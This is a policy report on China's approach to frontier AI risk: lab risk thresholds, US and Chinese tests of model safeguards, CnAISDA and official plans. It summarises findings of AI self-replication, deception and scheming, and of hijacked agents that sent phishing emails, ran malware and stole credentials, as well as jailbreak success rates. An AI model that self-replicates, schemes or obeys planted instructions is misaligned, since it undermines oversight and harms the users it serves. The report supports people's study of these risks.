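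In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) applied these thresholds to 18 models. Eight were from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest were American or French. None crossed a red line. An updated edition by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covered 13 newer models, again including eight Chinese ones, but only five of the seven risk areas.

| Risk area | Zone, July 2025 | Findings added in February 2026 |
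|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Models solve easy and medium tasks but fail at long, complex ones |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models are much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flaws in 1 to 5 per cent of training data can make a model dishonest in other areas |
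| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green | Safety reminders give only superficial protection when agents drift into unsafe behaviour |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which the system faces repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | Not rated | Not updated |

The laboratory was least sure about biological and chemical risks. It could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer answer would require detailed study of how an attacker might use them. The 2026 edition did not revisit the question, although TC260 had already named weapons misuse as a serious risk. The laboratory also observed that newer models tended to score worse on safety than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

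The yellow-zone rules are hard to apply to many of the models the laboratory tested. Thirteen of the 18, including all eight Chinese ones, were open-weight. Their developers would have to run the tests before release, while they could still control who used the models, but the laboratory tested models that were already public.

The two Shanghai teams reached different conclusions about self-replication in the same models. The laboratory's list included the versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that the Fudan researchers said in 2024 had crossed the red line. The laboratory placed only reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication, so these two, which are not reasoning models, must have been in the green zone. The results probably differed partly because the teams defined self-replication differently. The laboratory looked for a system that sets up a working copy on other machines or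 clusters without supervision, a stricter standard than the Fudan team used in its 2024 trials. An official who read both papers could have concluded either that the danger had arrived or that it required only routine monitoring.

The 2026 edition's overview of risk areas no longer assigns colours, which makes it less useful to a regulator looking for a threshold. The 2025 results were reassuring, but in August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

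### American and Chinese tests of safeguards

Other tests from 2025 measured how easily people could misuse Chinese models. On 30 September CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

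CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more. This gap made the weak safeguards somewhat less dangerous at the time, but downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", not as a contribution to shared safety, and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The release covered the models' cost and their repetition of Communist Party narratives as well as their security. In his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford accused the US government of turning open science into a security scare,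 and pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models.

That is a fair objection to Lutnick's rhetoric but not to the jailbreaking figures, since a model without backdoors can still help a criminal. A better objection is to the comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which people can reach only through services that their developers control. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the figures leave out any filters DeepSeek adds there. But criminals can run the downloaded copies too, so they were the right versions to test for misuse.

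CAISI took a less combative tone in its next evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. It found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's. On one test of exploiting known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent, against 36.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 66.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4. On another cyber test, it did no better than DeepSeek. The gap with Anthropic's models narrowed in 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released that June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of an Anthropic model from February, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

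In November 2025 CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, published results similar to those of the evaluation of "adversary AI", which Chinese officials could easily have dismissed. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of the time when faced with more advanced prompt attacks.

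The Chinese state institute and CAISI used different models and requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. But both found that the safeguards on popular Chinese models were easy to bypass, which makes it hard to attribute the US agency's result to politics alone.

### Traces in official texts

TC260 had mentioned self-replication in February and September 2024, before the first Fudan paper, so it did not get the idea from that paper. In January 2025, a month after the paper, TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards that included work on loss of control and proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against it. The plan was meant to put the September framework into practice, so its timing does not show that the paper prompted it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it was unclear whether anyone was writing the guide.

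Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025, is a better test of whether the Fudan results persuaded the drafters, because both Fudan papers and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results were public by then. If the drafters had been persuaded, one would expect them to treat self-replication as a present danger. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the relevant passage, which begins "In the future, it cannot be excluded" and lists the same steps towards seizing control, in the same order, as the year before. The wording therefore most closely matches TC260's own earlier text. In the preface, the committee said it had revised the framework because AI had progressed unexpectedly fast, citing powerful reasoning models and small, efficient open models.

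Under the new framework, sector regulators should also grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. This partly resembles the laboratory's method, which also considers capability and the setting of use. But these are obvious things for any risk assessor to consider, and TC260's three factors do not include the source of the threat.

Some of the people involved in the framework had probably heard of the findings. As Sheehan and Singer noted, its acknowledgements name research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba, whose model had done best in the first Fudan study. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website praising the framework's aim of keeping the technology under human control. The regulator evidently valued the laboratory's opinion, but the commentary doesn't show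 what influenced the framework, because Wang was commenting on a finished text.

The clearest recognition by an official came in July 2025 from Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the economic planning agency, the NDRC. At the Shanghai conference where the laboratory presented its framework, he cited the "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. This documents some influence, because an official of the agency that coordinates AI policy publicly adopted a laboratory's idea. But the idea was a year old and was not based on the test results.

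That same month, scientists close to the government went further. Researchers from the laboratory and the policy adviser Xue Lan signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with Hinton, Bengio and others. They wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' control. In earlier statements from the same series of meetings, experts had mostly described such behaviour as a future possibility, so the evidence had apparently changed their view.

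It had less effect at CAICT. In the report that contained the coding tests, the institute ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. As an example of AI developing self-awareness, it cited agents talking to each other in a non-human language. Almost a year after the first Fudan paper, CAICT had acted on misuse, which it had studied in its own experiments, but left loss of control for long-term monitoring. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines on AI emergencies that a Chinese standards body issued in late 2025 mention frontier risks only briefly.

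On their website, the Fudan researchers list as evidence of their impact a conversation with the British prime minister's AI adviser, work with DeepMind and Anthropic around the Paris summit of February 2025, and coverage in the foreign press. They name no Chinese ministry or standards body. This omission is weak evidence, because the site is in English and probably meant for foreign readers, and researchers may have reasons to keep quiet about advice to their own government. It is, however, consistent with the lack of any mention in the official texts.

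The signs of influence on companies are firmer. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had both included Z.AI's models in their tests. In November 2026, three contributors from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner on the 2025 framework, published the voluntary *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

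## February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris on 11 February 2025. The network represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Two of its members, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested Chinese models in 2025. The government supports the association, and its leading figures include some of the Chinese scientists and policy advisers who have warned most openly about losing control of AI. But it has no known budget, staff or legal powers, and by late 2026 there was no public sign that it had tested a model.

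### Why China needed a counterpart

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce risks from AI, often by testing advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals.

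It is still unclear why China was missing. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three guesses observers made at the time. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials in Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The Chinese delegation in Paris favoured the second explanation, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The delegation thought the network let Western governments standardise model testing and so write rules without China. Some Chinese experts worried that China would respond by setting up rival standards.

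Several Chinese researchers already wanted an institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, panellists welcomed the idea after the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety in the United States, commented on it. The Party's July resolution on AI safety oversight encouraged them, and over the following months several groups seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is also the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. There was no official announcement for months afterwards.

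Like Canada, France and India, the government settled on a network of existing institutions instead of a new agency. Singer and colleagues argue that this let it avoid choosing among rival bidders. When someone in Paris asked Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, why China had no institute, she said that a network allowed everyone to take part and share knowledge, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The first explanation is more convincing because the decision followed half a year of competing bids.

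### The launch in Paris

The association's website went online shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit, in English only and with many broken links. The launch was an official side event of the summit. More than 60 experts took part, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG and advises the State Council, chaired the meeting. He introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and as a way to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

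Much of the day was about the uses of AI. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory under the industry ministry, described its applications in farming, industry and health care. Two foreign guests spoke more directly about extreme risks. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before deployment, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, argued that preventing loss of control depended mainly on coordination between the few countries with the most advanced technology.

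The founding document that the association presented there went further than most Chinese texts of the time. Its six proposals are mainly for cooperation between governments, scientists and companies. They include joint work against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime, scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and more spending on safety research. The document also calls for the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is unusual for China because its companies give away so many models.

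In the English version, the drafters called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. In the Chinese version, they called only for early warning about such systems and did not mention thresholds. That is a weaker request, because setting a threshold means deciding in advance what would count as dangerous. Neither version is binding or assigns the association a specific task.

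In an article for the *South China Morning Post* that week, Fu replied to Bengio's warning that releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that people might misuse open-source models more easily, but argued that openness also made problems easier to find. Her argument works better for flaws in a model than for misuse, since a developer who learns of a danger cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

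### Members, money and powers

The eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Several already did the work of a safety institute, such as testing models or drafting standards.

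Unlike the other members, CCID had little to do with AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and provides services to trade bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle administration or represent industrial development among members more concerned with risk. The new municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, but Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, takes part through his post at the Institute of Automation.

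Tsinghua is the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Three of its leading figures work there:

- Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
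- Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's expert committee when, in 2021, it published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control.
- Fu Ying has been the association's main spokesperson, though its website did not list her. She led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.

Yao, Xue and Fu's access to senior officials does not make the association part of the government. Fu said in Paris that it had government support, and the Tsinghua organisers said the same. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC became the first official to confirm this publicly. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had thought the NDRC might be the department behind the association. Huo's statement is consistent with that guess but does not prove it.

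In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Geopolitechs described it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. No known law or regulation gives it any powers, so it presumably cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing or delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is very different.

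| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | New government organisation | Network of eight existing institutions |
| Resources in 2025 | £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff | No separate budget or dedicated staff known |
| Testing | Tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities | No public sign of its own tests; some members test models |
| Research | Includes work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophe | Done by members in their own names |
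| Work abroad | Exchanges with other institutes | Its main function: representing China in dialogue |

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Xue had been warning in international meetings about extreme risks for over a year before the association existed. In October 2023 Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first of its five meetings took place that month at Ditchley Park.

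The second dialogue, in Beijing in 2024, produced a list of red lines, including the one against self-replication. At the third, in Venice later that year, participants called AI safety a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That July, Xue had led the drafting of a paper on the same idea by several Chinese institutions. When CnAISDA asked for agreement on "risks and red lines" a few months later, it used language from statements its leading members had already signed at these meetings.

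Yao, Xue and Fu all signed the Shanghai Consensus, the statement of the fourth dialogue in July 2025. The Shanghai Consensus warns about systems that undermine human control. It also calls on developers to give assurance that their frontier models are safe, countries to commit to verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and funders to invest in systems that are safe by design.

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was mainly about misuse. The participants, including Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang, drafted and signed a statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The signatories expected people outside government with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but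 that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage.

The signatories wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure first. They also wanted leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for cyberattack capabilities. Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds above which a model must be tested before release and its release may be delayed. The signatories asked for a "legal compact" on this because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. Developers of the most capable models should give trusted defenders early access to repair flaws, and should check the identity of other users.

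The signatories reported that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on biology tasks such as writing laboratory protocols. They saw biological attacks as a slower danger than cyberattacks, but one that could cause mass casualties. Their main proposal for open-weight models was to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which TC260 had also recommended in 2024. They admitted that filtering might only slow the spread of this knowledge. They also wanted the law to require companies that make DNA and other genetic material to screen orders, and wanted regulators to have early access to high-risk models, under a tiered system like the one for biological laboratories. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the later risks for which the cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

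Most of these requests were for powers CnAISDA lacks. The statement is therefore good evidence of what Yao thinks should happen, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government intends. The dialogues are meetings of scientists and policy experts, and nobody signs on behalf of a state.

### What the association has done since

The association's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, it was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part, as did Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor of Shanghai, who called for an urgent global consensus on AI safety.

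The most notable warning came from Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, who called AI a "double-edged sword" and said that people could misuse advanced systems for CBRN weapons. TC260 had named most of these dangers in its framework ten months earlier, but Yu's warning mattered because CAICT tests models and helps write standards for the industry ministry. The plenary also released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies.

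CnAISDA was much less visible at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, possibly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year. Two Tsinghua experts contributed to the summit's working groups, and one attended a side event on frontier AI safety. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) describes them as representatives of the institute and the Chinese delegation, and does not mention CnAISDA.

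On 18 July 2026, at the World AI Conference, the association held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, one of the priorities of the London statement. More than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three main risks of frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He said that safety needed open methods and reproducible evaluations, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

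The speakers also described technical work by the association's members rather than by the association itself. Yao presented safety benchmarks and automated tests by a Tsinghua team. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a "maturity model" for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, another member, began its own round of safety assessments in 2026 and invited companies to register. The association promised to continue research on evaluation, but it has no publicly known test results, technical reports or joint tests with a foreign institute.

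Members have found foreign partners without the association. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the UK institute's Inspect software in its 2025 evaluations. Cooperation with the United States is harder. In March 2025 Washington put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still allowed, but the limits are vague enough to discourage technical exchanges.

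### Diplomatic front or source of influence

There is a good case that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front. It launched abroad, in English, soon after other governments formed a network without China, and its known events have had large foreign audiences. Geopolitechs doubted that a list of famous institutions would mean much without an agenda, authority or resources. Even Singer and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, think the government probably backed it mostly to take part in global discussions.

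Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest respond to this criticism in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They agree that the association is "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and has taken little substantive action, but point out that it brings together some of the most respected people in Chinese AI policy and that its members do real testing. They think it could grow into something more important, and that a larger role inside China would be the best sign that the leadership takes frontier risks seriously. No such role was publicly visible by late 2026.

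The association's influence on the leadership is harder to show. Singer and colleagues saw a possible sign of it in the summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which had stronger language on AI risks. But the association was only two months old, and Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member. The scientists' ideas may have reached the leaders by several routes.

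The disagreement continued after the 2026 Shanghai conference, from which two contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) drew different conclusions. Paul Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. He sees a maturing system in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information. He found that Chinese developers treated it as a matter of compliance and gave little thought to loss of control.

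Both may be right, since Triolo mostly described research institutes, while Graylin mostly described regulators and companies. Triolo acknowledges that his account is weakest on whether the institutes have authority. He found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it would evaluate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly concluded in mid-2026 that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

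It is therefore mostly fair to call the association a front, but unfair to say the same of its members, who have better ways than the association to influence policy at home. In 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a new group on AI safety standards, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website lists both men among its leading figures. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, on 31 March. The other vice-chairs come from three bodies outside CnAISDA: the national cyber emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

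## 2025: the leadership warns of AI risks and orders rapid adoption

The scientists in CnAISDA can advise China's leaders but cannot order anyone to act. In 2025 the leaders themselves began to use stronger language about AI risk. Between January and July they raised it in Davos, in a national emergency plan, at a Politburo meeting and at a conference in Shanghai. In August the State Council told every ministry and region to spread AI agents and smart devices through the country. It set numerical targets for 2027 and 2030, whereas the warnings had included no comparable numbers or deadlines.

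### The warnings

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, took a question about AI after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He said that a driver on an expressway "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without knowing that the brake worked, according to the official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). He was recommending safety as a condition for moving quickly on AI, and he thought China already met that condition because it had "robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures".

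He warned most vividly about a race between states. He said disorderly competition over AI would become a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected threat. He wanted the UN to play the central role in writing rules and cited its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, which suggests that he had large dangers in mind. But he did not mention AI-made weapons or systems that escape human control.

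The English versions of Ding's answer differ on one point. In the official version, China "strives to keep innovation from going astray", while in Geopolitechs (2025) he speaks of ensuring the "right degree" of innovation. Only the second wording is about the amount of innovation rather than its direction, and so implies that a country could have too much. That phrase alone is therefore not a sound basis for quoting Ding as favouring limits.

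On 25 February Xinhua published a new National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party Central Committee and the State Council had issued to replace one from 2005. It requires local authorities and ministries to monitor a long list of hazards, including earthquakes, animal diseases and unusual financial movements. "AI safety" (*rengong zhineng anquan*) is the last item on the list and the plan's only mention of AI.

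The plan has no separate class for AI emergencies. Its four classes are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. The plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents and makes the CAC responsible for coordinating the response to them, so the CAC would clearly handle an AI-enabled cyberattack. An AI agent that escaped human control would fit none of the classes until it broke into a network or damaged something.

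Two general rules could still matter for loss of control. Officials must decisively raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous, and any organisation involved in an emergency must act at once to contain it and report truthfully. The second rule would apply to AI developers as well as chemical plants, but it takes effect only once an emergency has begun, so it doesn't give developers a reason to look for dangerous capabilities beforehand.

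On 25 April, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, more than six years after the first. Xi Jinping told the session that AI brought "risks and challenges not seen before", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and for "systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

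Specialists disagreed about how much was new. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented, and that such summaries seldom spend a whole paragraph on safety. But they thought the speech amplified existing policy and did not change its direction. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely it resembled earlier Party messages. Xi described no specific danger and did not mention language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the meeting discussed frontier risks.

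Only one of the summary's six paragraphs on Xi's speech concerns risk. The others are mainly about chips, basic software, industrial use, education and international cooperation.

Some of the debate is about how to translate one word. In Chinese, Xi called the opportunities *qiansuo weiyou* ("never before existing") and the risks *qiansuo weiyu* ("never before encountered"). Two American translations, CSET's version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) and CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, use "unprecedented" for both. Xinhua's own English version describes the risks as "not seen before", which sounds milder, but the difference is probably stylistic. When officials reused the same Chinese sentence in July, their English version also called the risks "unprecedented".

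In April, Xi used "controllable" to describe AI that people can keep in check, but also chips and software, where "autonomous and controllable" means free of foreign dependence. A count of how often Chinese leaders call for controllable AI would mix the two meanings.

Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April, spoke publicly about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He argued that AI was showing an ability to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). He also warned that rushing AI into use might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. If he did, the leaders approved a large adoption programme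 four months after hearing one of the main arguments against rapid adoption.

Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference on 26 July. He said, much as he had in 2024, that humanity should always control AI, and he proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The organisers also released a plan with 13 proposals, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The tenth proposal, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, emergency response, and ways to trace AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". The twelfth suggests platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

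The Action Plan contains more methods than Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 but is vaguer about the dangers. The Initiative mentioned terrorists and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Action Plan leaves out both points and refers only to "controllability" and "misuse".

Its standing is also uncertain, because the conference, not the central government, issued it, and Concordia AI could find no public body in charge of carrying it out. China gave it diplomatic weight four days later by sending it to the UN Secretary-General, as the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) records, but developers still have no obligation to follow it.

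The Chinese and English versions differ here too. The English states as fact that AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity", while the Chinese says it "can also be" one. The Chinese is more specific on safety and calls for mechanisms to share "threat information", while the English refers loosely to sharing information and responding to "risks and threats".

### DeepSeek and open models

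Ding gave his answer in Davos just as the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention. Its reasoning model R1, released that month, performed well, cost little to run and was free to download. The Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that by March, Chinese organisations had connected DeepSeek's models to web portals, cloud platforms and government systems, and people were using them in medicine, education and business. He called this an AI "enlightenment" for the entire population. The models spread this widely with little outside testing. CAISI did not publish its figures on how easily people could bypass their safeguards until the end of September.

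The leadership apparently saw no need to change course. In the DigiChina forum, the researcher Kristy Loke concluded from the April session that the government would keep supporting AI without trying to run the industry itself, and that it hoped to win the competition with the United States through adoption instead of a race to AGI. Paul Triolo, reading the same text, thought that Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that Xi's words on chips were a direct response to US export controls. Both interpretations lead to the same policy of using AI widely and depending less on other countries.

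Open-weight models suit that policy because any Chinese company or office can adopt them cheaply and they win users abroad. At the July conference, officials launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative. The summary in the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) promises responsible AI and respect for intellectual property but does not mention misuse. The Action Plan included somewhat stronger safeguards. It called for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities" and limited the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, without defining the term. Xi was still encouraging open source a year later, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

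### AI Plus

In its opinions on AI Plus, dated 21 August 2025 and published on 26 August, the State Council called for AI to be widely and deeply integrated into six areas by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. It said the "penetration rate" (*pujilü*) of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" should exceed 70 per cent by then and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, it said, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

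Smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, household robots and wearable devices, so ordinary phone sales could meet much of the target. The figures do not mean that AI should run 70 per cent of the economy or that 70 per cent of companies should use agents. The State Council gave no starting figure and did not say whether it was counting people, households or businesses, so an official could probably find a way to report that the target had been met.

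The programme's instructions are clearer than its targets. Ministries and local governments must carry it out, with the NDRC coordinating. The State Council told them to promote agents and smart devices in fields including finance, law, transport and logistics, and to improve the rules that tolerate failed experiments. Universities should count contributions to open-source projects towards students' credits and academics' records. The passage on open source sets no safety conditions.

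A programme that puts agents into payment systems and freight networks gives them more of the access they would need to do damage if people lost control of them. It may be worthwhile, but it makes reliable limits on what agents can do more urgent.

The last of the programme's 14 main points covers safety. The State Council named three sources of risk: models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, hallucinations, and discrimination by algorithms. It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It asked for forward-looking assessment and repeated, almost word for word, Xi's April call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Within four months, Xi's remark at a closed meeting had become an instruction to the whole government, but the instruction did not specify which dangers to monitor.

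In the preceding point, the government promises further work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI and says it will "optimise" safety assessment and filing. In Chinese administrative language, "optimise" can mean making procedures stricter or making them faster. Faster seems more likely here because the programme is about adoption.

### The five-year plan for 2026–2030

The legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026). It was the first five-year plan since ChatGPT popularised the current generation of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 mentions of AI and reported that AI safety had entered a five-year plan for the first time. The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the text of the plan, describes itself as a statement of the state's strategic intentions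 and the government's priorities. Ministries must work towards the plan, but it is not a set of rules for AI companies.

The draft that the government released a week earlier combined both lines of policy. It called for faster breakthroughs in chips and foundation models and for a "beneficial, safe and fair development environment", which echoes Xi's words from April 2025, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). It also called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI" and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, operators and users. The life-cycle system could be the most important of these ideas because, if ministries build it as described, it would cover models during training, before anyone outside the company can use them.

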